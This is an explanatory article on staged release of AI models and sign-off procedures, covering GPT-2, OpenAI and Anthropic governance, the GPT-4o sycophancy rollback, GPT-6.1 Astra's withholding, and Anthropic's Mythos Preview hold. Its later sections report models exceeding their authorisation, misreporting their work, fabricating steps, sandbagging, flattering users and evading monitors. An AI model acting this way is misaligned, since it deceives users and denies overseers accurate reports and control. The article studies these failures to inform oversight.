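# Staged release of new AI systems with waiting periods and team sign-off

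## What a staged release is and where the practice comes from

In a staged release, a developer gives more people access to a new AI system, or gives the system more permissions, in steps, and looks for faults between them. Access may be limited to a few testers, the whole staff or some outside partners before anyone with an account can use the system. In AI the practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, published its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months.

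### Stages and permissions

A model today usually passes through four stages. In the research stage, only the people building it can run it, and they normally do so in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other machines. Internal deployment starts when the developer's staff use the model for real work, which can happen before a public release or without one. A limited release gives access to a chosen group outside the company, such as vetted partners. A general release gives access to anyone who accepts the terms of service.

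Companies define these stages a little differently. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's policy statement of November 2026, has a single stage of "external deployment" for everyone outside the company. It attaches a main protection to each stage: sandboxing during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model (alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions), then defences against misuse and misalignment at scale. Internal deployment can give a model wide access before the public has heard of it. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the statement by IT之家, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, but once a model reaches internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

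Each stage of a release determines who may use a model. The developer decides separately what the model may do for those users, and can grant or withhold each permission individually.

| Permission | What it allows | Why a developer might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The model talks with users. In open interaction it may converse with anyone admitted, on any permitted subject, without a case-by-case human check | Bad answers reach many people before anyone notices |
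| Tools | The model takes actions through software as well as producing text (agentic use) | A mistake alters files, accounts or code |
| Internet access | The model reaches machines that the developer does not control | The developer may be unable to undo what happens there |
| Memory | The model carries information from one session to the next | An error or a planted instruction persists |
| Fine-tuning | Users train the model further on their own data | Users can train the safeguards away |
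| Work on successors | The model helps to research or build the next model | Flaws may pass into the next model, and development speeds up |

Two developers used single permissions this way in late 2026. After a pause, OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only once it had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on future models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

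A hold, also called a cooling-off period or waiting period, is a minimum time during which the developer bars a new model from stated uses. The checkout is the set of tests and reviews carried out during a hold. Testers often work on a snapshot, or checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training, and users may eventually get a later version. A clearance team, drawn from several disciplines, gathers the evidence and recommends for or against moving to the next stage. Clearance is the recorded decision by named people that the model may enter that stage. The team may set out its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and its behaviour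 during the checkout may then be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

### GPT-2

Withholding a model in 2019 went against the field's norms. Researchers usually published a paper and put the code, often with the trained model, on a public site so that others could check the result and build on it. Shevlane describes this practice in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. The field treated trained models as scientific knowledge, and hardly anyone asked whether a model was also a dangerous machine.

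OpenAI broke with this on 14 February 2019, when it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. It kept back the dataset, the training code and the large model's weights, also called parameters, which are the 1.5 billion numerical values that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse.

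OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped the delay would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to talk.

In May, OpenAI adopted a plan for staged release, along with partnership-based sharing. Under staged release, it would publish successively larger versions, leaving time after each to study the model's properties and the effects of the release. Under partnership-based sharing, it would give selected outside researchers early access to the larger models. OpenAI said that before the May release it had considered how easily people of varying skill could get coherent text out of each size, what uses it had seen or could infer, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would publish something equivalent. The four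 public releases had 124 million parameters (February), 355 million (May), 774 million (August) and 1.5 billion (November). OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.

By August four institutions were studying the larger models, and OpenAI published some of their early results. Cornell University tested whether people believe machine-written news. In one cohort 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The University of Oregon was building probes for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied misuse by extremists, and by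 November it had fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions.

OpenAI estimated that a working detector for the model's output would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. At 95% accuracy, a platform screening a million posts would misjudge 50,000 of them. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for use without human judgement and other evidence.

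OpenAI's August post had left open the possibility that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, would stop the last release. Neither did, and OpenAI published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). To explain its reasoning, OpenAI cited another Cornell survey, in which the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May model. The last step therefore added little persuasive power to what was already public. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It described the whole staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report whose lead author was Irene Solaiman.

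By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers cooperated by staging their own releases, including Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had a similar model called Grover. Others saw no reason to do so. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. By the end of August, Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had recreated an open-source version. By November, language models larger than GPT-2 were publicly available, so the withheld weights can have protected very little. OpenAI said it was finishing the sequence anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. A developer that stages the release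 of weights depends on every capable competitor holding back as well.

### Was the danger overstated?

Many academics criticized OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 from the first day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarized their complaint at the time, which was that the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. In reactions collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hype, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl called it good work, but wrote that withholding the model inflated its importance and prevented others from replicating it.

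Cohen raised a more practical objection in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that a language model is the best available tool for spotting its own output, so withholding it slows defenders more than imitators. OpenAI's results partly support him, since detectors trained on text from larger models were more accurate and robust. But OpenAI had already published a large dataset of text from all four model sizes in May, so defenders could study the models' output months before they had the weights.

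*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended OpenAI's approach. It responded to the comparison with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that if the field ever succeeds in building artificial general intelligence, it will need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone has to create those examples where none exist. His argument did not depend on GPT-2 being especially dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate but might be valuable as a precedent.

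Huyen's view fits the evidence best. Nine months of monitoring found no strong sign of harm, which favours the critics, although OpenAI could see only part of what people did with the published models. But the waiting periods produced measurements of credibility and detectability that nobody had in February. None of the findings led OpenAI to cancel a stage, so the case shows that developers can learn from a waiting period, but not whether they would act on bad news.

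### From publishing weights to widening access

OpenAI continued to stage its releases after GPT-2, but it began staging access to a model rather than publication of the model itself. It kept GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on its own computers, and outside developers used it through an application programming interface (API), which let them send requests to the model and receive its answers. At first they could only query it. A company that releases a model this way can see who is using it, limit how much they use it, add functions such as fine-tuning later, and withdraw access.

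Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, written after she had moved to Hugging Face, arranged the options on a scale with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer, or outside one part of it, can use the system;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, through a simple interface on the developer's servers;
- access through the cloud or an API, which allows more research but still leaves the developer able to track use;
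- downloadable, where users get the weights but perhaps not the training data;
- fully open, with every component public.

Systems nearer the open end of the scale are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because the other five levels describe access at one moment, while a staged release changes access over time and can move through several of them. Solaiman found no standard length for the intervals between stages, but observed that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

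Her account of Stable Diffusion shows how abruptly such a movement can end. In 2022 Stability AI, which developed this image generator, gave access to a copy on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after hosted access began. A developer can reverse a stage only while no one else has a copy of the model, because it can then close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off. It can do none of this to a file on other people's computers, whose owners can also remove any safety filters that came with it. The staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness by design. If the August model had proved harmful, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release but could not have recalled the August one.

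The meaning of "staged release" has therefore changed since 2019, when each stage was a new and larger model, published permanently. Now the model usually stays the same and runs on the developer's servers, and each stage admits more people or grants more permissions. In some ways this is better for finding faults, because testers can study the model that the public will get, whereas the GPT-2 releases let the public study a weaker version first. But the developer also decides who gets access. Solaiman's timeline shows large companies closing or restricting their more powerful models after GPT-2, and she warns that closed release concentrates power in a few firms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who receives early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing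 access if they published unflattering results.

### What a hold is for

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to allow time for bias tests, for preparations against misuse, and for society to get used to large language models. These reasons serve two purposes, finding faults and letting other people prepare. Developers have since added a third, slowing development itself. The purpose determines when a waiting period may end.

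A waiting period meant for finding faults should last as long as the faults take to appear. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a waiting period of this kind: Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff could use the model more widely as an agent. Such a period is more useful when a developer's other tests are weaker, and a sceptic can call it unnecessary where the other safeguards work.

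When a release is delayed to give others time to prepare, the delay's usefulness depends on what they do with it. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems, web browsers and other code, and Anthropic limited its release. When *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* was published, 99% of those vulnerabilities had not yet been fixed. Months of further testing by Anthropic would not have fixed them, because the repairs were up to the people who maintain the software.

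When a waiting period is meant to slow development, the delay itself is the benefit, so good test results are no reason to end it early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justified the 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors as a way to keep development from accelerating out of control, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Whether a waiting period is long enough depends on what the developer wants it to achieve. Fourteen days may be ample for running a set of tests but do little to slow a project that takes many months.

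## Who must sign off, and on what evidence

Before training finishes, a developer should settle who decides that a waiting period is over and the model may move to the next stage, and what would count as a reason to refuse. At that point nobody knows how good the model will be or has promised it to customers, but people who write the rules later already know which rule would delay the launch.

### Dividing the work

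Sign-off requires someone to gather evidence, someone to make a recommendation and someone to decide, and someone should be able to overrule a bad decision. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes how OpenAI divided these roles in a plan published in December 2023. A Preparedness team would test models and write reports on them, a Safety Advisory Group would review the reports, the company's leaders would decide, and the board of directors could veto the decision. With its safeguards in place, a model had to score "medium" or lower on a four-level risk scale to be deployed, and "high" or lower to be developed further. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms. Management therefore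 chose the people who might advise it to hold a product back.

OpenAI revised the scheme in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, the company's leaders can approve or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides "oversight". That power is vaguer than the 2023 veto, since a committee can oversee a decision without being able to stop it.

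Separating the advice from the decision keeps the question of whether a model is safe apart from the question of whether its benefits justify the remaining risk. If one group answers both at once, nobody can tell afterwards which answer led to the launch. If the advisers write down their view first, a leader who wants to launch anyway has to overrule them on the record.

Several teams gather the evidence at OpenAI. Its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) lists a preparedness team, which forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, and research teams for safety and alignment. It also lists platform safety teams, which write the usage policies, watch how released models behave and pass on what they learn. These last teams know how earlier models failed in practice, but a developer could easily leave them out of a clearance because most of their work starts after launch.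 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, relates the company's practices to Californian and European law. Besides tests of the new model, its sources of evidence include outside research, market analysis, expert advice, experience with other released models and investigations of incidents.

The developer also needs to write down its standard in advance, so that anyone can see if it later lowers it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, favour pairs of thresholds, one for risk and one for control. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they cannot, the developer pauses. A hypothetical developer might decide that once a model can break into a practice network unaided, monitoring must catch 99 of 100 staged attacks before staff may connect the model to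 the internet.

The record of the decision should identify the snapshot, the permissions it covers, the evidence, any conditions, and the names of those who decided. It should also include any dissent, so that a later investigator can tell whether a fault went unnoticed or whether somebody noticed it and others discounted it.

### What each discipline can see

A clearance team draws on several disciplines because a model can pass every test in one field and fail in another.

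| Discipline | What it examines | A fault that the others could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the model does what developers and users intend, especially during long tasks | The model completes its task by exceeding its permissions |
| Interpretability | The computations inside the model | The model recognises a test but its written output gives no sign of this |
| Security | Sandboxes, networks, passwords and the protection of the weights | A badly configured network gives the model a way out |
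| Misuse | What a hostile user can get from the model | A refusal disappears when the user rewords the request |
| Law | Legal duties and the company's own published promises | A launch that looks safe breaks a commitment in the company's safety policy |
| User wellbeing | Effects on ordinary people who rely on the model | The model pleases users while encouraging bad decisions |

The legal reviewer has become more important as governments have begun to hold companies to their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point to a California law, SB-53, which fines large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

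One discipline's findings can also change how another's should be interpreted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In the company's tests of biological capability, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on one set and slightly better on a harder one. A reviewer responsible only for misuse might have concluded that the danger had hardly grown. But OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in the new model, and Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements in biology. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back. This is a guess, and the tests may simply have measured different abilities, since SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model weak at devising threats. But only a team that sees both the biology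 scores and the evidence on evaluation awareness can ask whether the model held back.

Dividing the work by type of harm can also leave gaps. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome. If customers will run a model as a group of agents, somebody on the clearance team has to test it that way.

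### OpenAI's procedure of November 2026

OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November 2026 requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. The reviewers judge whether the company's protections are together sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI groups these protections into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others may still prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff.

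OpenAI's sandbox matters most during research, when the company is least certain of a model's alignment. OpenAI tests the sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, reach the live internet or contact agents on the other side of a barrier. The sandbox protects much less in internal deployment, where, according to IT之家, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. The company watches especially for models that bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

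Clearance for one stage is therefore weak evidence that a model is ready for the next. A mild tendency to exceed instructions may be tolerable in a sealed environment, where the model can reach almost nothing, but it is much more serious in a model that can edit the company's code. Before each step, reviewers need fresh evidence about the layer of protection that the next stage will rely on more.

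Some layers are easier to check than others. Reviewers can time OpenAI's shutdown system, the Control Room, which IT之家 reports can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Monitoring is harder to judge because it depends partly on the model. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, is easier to catch than one that leaves the intention out. In the parts of the GPT-6.2 Astra system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Thezvi also notes that, for now, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

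Even a careful review can miss failures that appear in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The case supports having a separate internal stage, and it shows that a model can pass every test because the tests don't yet cover the ways it fails.

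The November statement is less firm about who makes the decision. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On that wording, every model needs a safety review, but the review need not go to either body. In August 2026 OpenAI was also rewriting the underlying rules, the Preparedness Framework, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company may have good reasons to revise thresholds that date largely from 2023, but it is then setting the standard while judging particular models against it, which advance rules should prevent.

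### Arguing that a model is safe

A safety case requires the developer to explain how the evidence from all these teams supports a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and ties each case to a given context. In a staged release, an argument that covers conversation with vetted partners therefore does not cover agentic use by the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the duty to development, so a developer should be able to explain why it considers a system safe enough to train and modify, as well as to release.

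Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments on which AI safety cases typically rely: the model lacks the dangerous capability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the capability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first is the simplest, but it is becoming unavailable for capable models. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its case for release has to rest on the safeguards and the model's behaviour. Good behaviour in tests is less convincing when a model is better at recognising that it is being tested, and monitoring is a weaker safeguard when the model is better at evading it. A written argument shows which claims the release depends on, so reviewers can challenge those claims first, whereas a list of passed tests could conceal these weaknesses.

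In a post of 29 September 2026, reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called its safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines in the post applied only to reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and did not cover internal or external deployment. In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases as a process and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

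Several of the September guidelines concern the quality of the evidence for later clearances. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that block further progress. They should keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, to help investigators reconstruct incidents. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

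One weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to launch the product also writes the argument for launching it. A clearance team can reduce this bias by assigning someone to argue for refusal, but it cannot remove it while everyone involved works for the same company.

### Who can challenge management elsewhere

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also name bodies above the testing teams. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sent high-risk cases to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors. At Google DeepMind, when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve the response plan. The company gives three examples, joined by "and/or": the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind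 Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Outsiders therefore cannot tell in advance which council will review a plan, or whether one could block a plan that another accepts.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The median for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, was 20%, but a company that copied the best governance practice among its competitors would have scored 75%. The researchers suggest that governance is easier to improve than risk analysis because other industries have already worked out how to do it.

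Companies scored lowest on giving a role to people with the standing to challenge management. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, in a policy that assigns responsibility to a named officer, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or could veto it.

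These figures measure what companies have promised in writing. A company may have strict habits despite a vague framework, or a detailed framework that nobody reads. The researchers acknowledge this and that their scoring is subjective, and they consider low scores natural in a young field. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. But when a document leaves the veto unclear, employees who want to object know no better than outsiders whose refusal would count.

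### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published a detailed account of an approval that went wrong. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI reported had 500 million weekly users (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

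The update had gone through the normal review. OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff talked with the model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Separate safety tests could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track its general progress. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

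The automated results were good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well.

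The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test then judged the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on that measure, so the test could not show whether it was winning approval in a bad way. The new reward was also one of several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. This is a good reason to require sign-off on the finished version as a whole, even if each change has passed on its own.

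OpenAI began the launch on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed. It promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative or the A/B results look good.

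That promise is hard to keep because testers often have vague reservations about a new model, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But besides launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it while somebody asked the testers what felt wrong, wrote a test for it and ran the test on the old and new versions. A clearance procedure can make this automatic. An unexplained concern from an experienced tester would extend the wait by a fixed time, and the team would have to explain the concern or record that it could not.

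### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. It announced on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation, and that it fell short in how it reported its work to the user (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

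The two faults make each other worse. When an agent exceeds its authority, its user can correct the mistake if the agent reports it, but may never learn of it if the agent gives a misleading account of its work.

Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which is when a model gives up on a difficult task. An agent that meets an obstacle, such as a file it has no permission to open, can stop, ask the user or look for a way round. Developers want agents to be persistent, because one that stops at every difficulty is of little use, but some ways round an obstacle go beyond what the user has authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but failed to stay within scope. If OpenAI had combined the two in a single score, the gain in persistence could have hidden that failure. A clearance team should therefore set a separate minimum for each.

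In both cases the model had improved on a measure that customers care about, and there was evidence of bad behaviour. OpenAI gave priority to the improvement in 2025 and to the bad behaviour in 2026. The change probably reflects some learning, but the evidence was also different. In 2026 the safety staff had poor test results, whereas in 2025 the testers had only an impression. The refusal shows that OpenAI will act on a failed alignment test. It does not show whether the company would now block a launch because experienced people felt uneasy, which it promised to do after GPT-4o.

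The circumstances also made refusal easier than usual. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Launching a model with a known tendency to overstep would have been awkward that week. A refusal made under less scrutiny, with a competitor about to launch, would be stronger evidence that the safety team is independent.

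OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after rejecting GPT-6.1. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since the published comparison is with GPT-6. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted in reactions collected by Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation or by reporting back. Without a published minimum standard, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

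### Is the sign-off real?

An outsider can first ask whether the people who review a model can block its release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release, but the company's leaders decide. An adviser without a veto can still have influence if leaders would find it hard to overrule the advice, for example because the board automatically receives a copy. If leaders can overrule the advice privately, its influence depends on how much weight they choose to give it.

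It also helps to know whether the reviewers have ever refused a release. OpenAI can cite GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. A record with no refusals might mean that every model was ready, so delays and conditions matter too. A team that often asks for another week of tests is probably doing its job. Even a refusal leaves some doubt about who was responsible for it. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to determine how the company had reached this one. Jackson also gave the company credit, but argued that a private company should not be the one deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Their concern is that the next decision depends on the same company's goodwill. California's attorney general is less confident in that goodwill, and alleges in a lawsuit that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development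 ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the lawsuit, and a court has yet to test the claim.

Finally, somebody outside the chain of command has to learn what the reviewers said. The Wall Street Journal first reported the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra. The public knows about the GPT-4o testers' doubts because OpenAI chose to describe them after withdrawing the update. If the flattery had been a little less obvious, OpenAI might have kept the update in place and never disclosed the doubts. A developer can avoid relying on chance by sending every clearance, with any dissent, to its board or an outside assessor on the day of the decision.

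## The hold before a developer's own staff may use the model

A developer may delay even internal deployment of a new model, because staff can give it access that no customer would have. In the best-documented example, from February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published six weeks later, describes the procedure and the faults that the procedure missed.

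### Why Anthropic added a hold

With earlier models, Anthropic let its staff use a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Early snapshots could therefore go straight into agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model edits files and runs commands. Some of these tools ran in "auto mode", where software, rather than the user, blocks risky actions.

Anthropic changed this practice because Mythos Preview improved so quickly during training. Early signs suggested very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic worried that a misaligned model running inside its systems might act against the company's interests or damage its infrastructure. It acted on what the model might be able to do, without evidence that the model was hostile. Possible capability is a sensible trigger for a first hold because a developer usually learns how capable a model is before it learns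 how the model behaves in real work.

### The 24 hours

Anthropic blocked the first deployable version of the model from agentic use and restricted it to a small testing group. A team from alignment, interpretability and security then ran about a dozen lightweight sets of tests in parallel. These were the main ones:

| Test | What the team did | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Had another AI model play the user in a large number of simulated situations | Bad behaviour across many kinds of request |
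| Audit with evaluation awareness suppressed | Repeated the audit while altering the model's internal activity, so that it was less likely to register a test | Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
| Evasion of safeguards | Measured abilities that would help a model get past monitoring, such as completing a hidden side task | Whether monitoring would still work once staff used the model |
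| Sandbagging checks | Looked for deliberate underperformance in tests of dangerous capabilities | Capability scores that are too low |
| Single-pass reasoning | Measured how much the model can work out in one pass through its network, before it writes anything | Reasoning that a monitor could never read |
| Replay of real work | Gave the model a week of prompts that staff had sent to coding agents, and monitored the results offline | Faults in the kind of work the model was about to do |
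| Training review | Examined the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning | Bad habits that had already appeared in training |
| Red-teaming | Had security specialists try to get the model to copy out its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, on which its other keys depend | A willingness to cause losses that nobody could reverse |

The second test addresses the risk that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from the model's main behavioural tests, Anthropic later found signs in its internal activity that it was considering whether it was being tested, though it usually did not mention this in its written reasoning. If a model behaves well in an ordinary audit and badly in the altered one, the testers know that the ordinary result is unreliable.

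At the end, the team combined its findings into a single recommendation. Research leadership reviewed it and lifted the block, and the first early version became available to staff on 24 February. The leaders who made the decision had not gathered the evidence, but they had an interest in the outcome because they also run teams that benefit from having a stronger model sooner.

### What the team found

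The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims of the model's own that conflict with its developers' intentions, and recommended going ahead. The snapshot refused to help steal weights or root keys, even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of following it.

Other results were concerning. The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging it. It could also reason much further in a single pass, which makes it more plausible that a model could plan without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. It tended to misrepresent its work by making up steps or input data and, in difficult mathematics, by knowingly submitting incorrect proofs. Anthropic thought the model's competence made these faults harder to spot in transcripts, though it could still detect them.

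The first two warnings concern monitoring, which was about to become one of the company's main protections. A clearance team that learns of these warnings can attach conditions to its approval, such as having a person read a sample of long sessions or withholding some permissions for the first week. Anthropic's account of the hold mentions no such conditions, only the recommendation to proceed.

### What emerged in use

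Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with early versions of the model. It acknowledges that it did not know how much risk those versions posed when it first deployed them.

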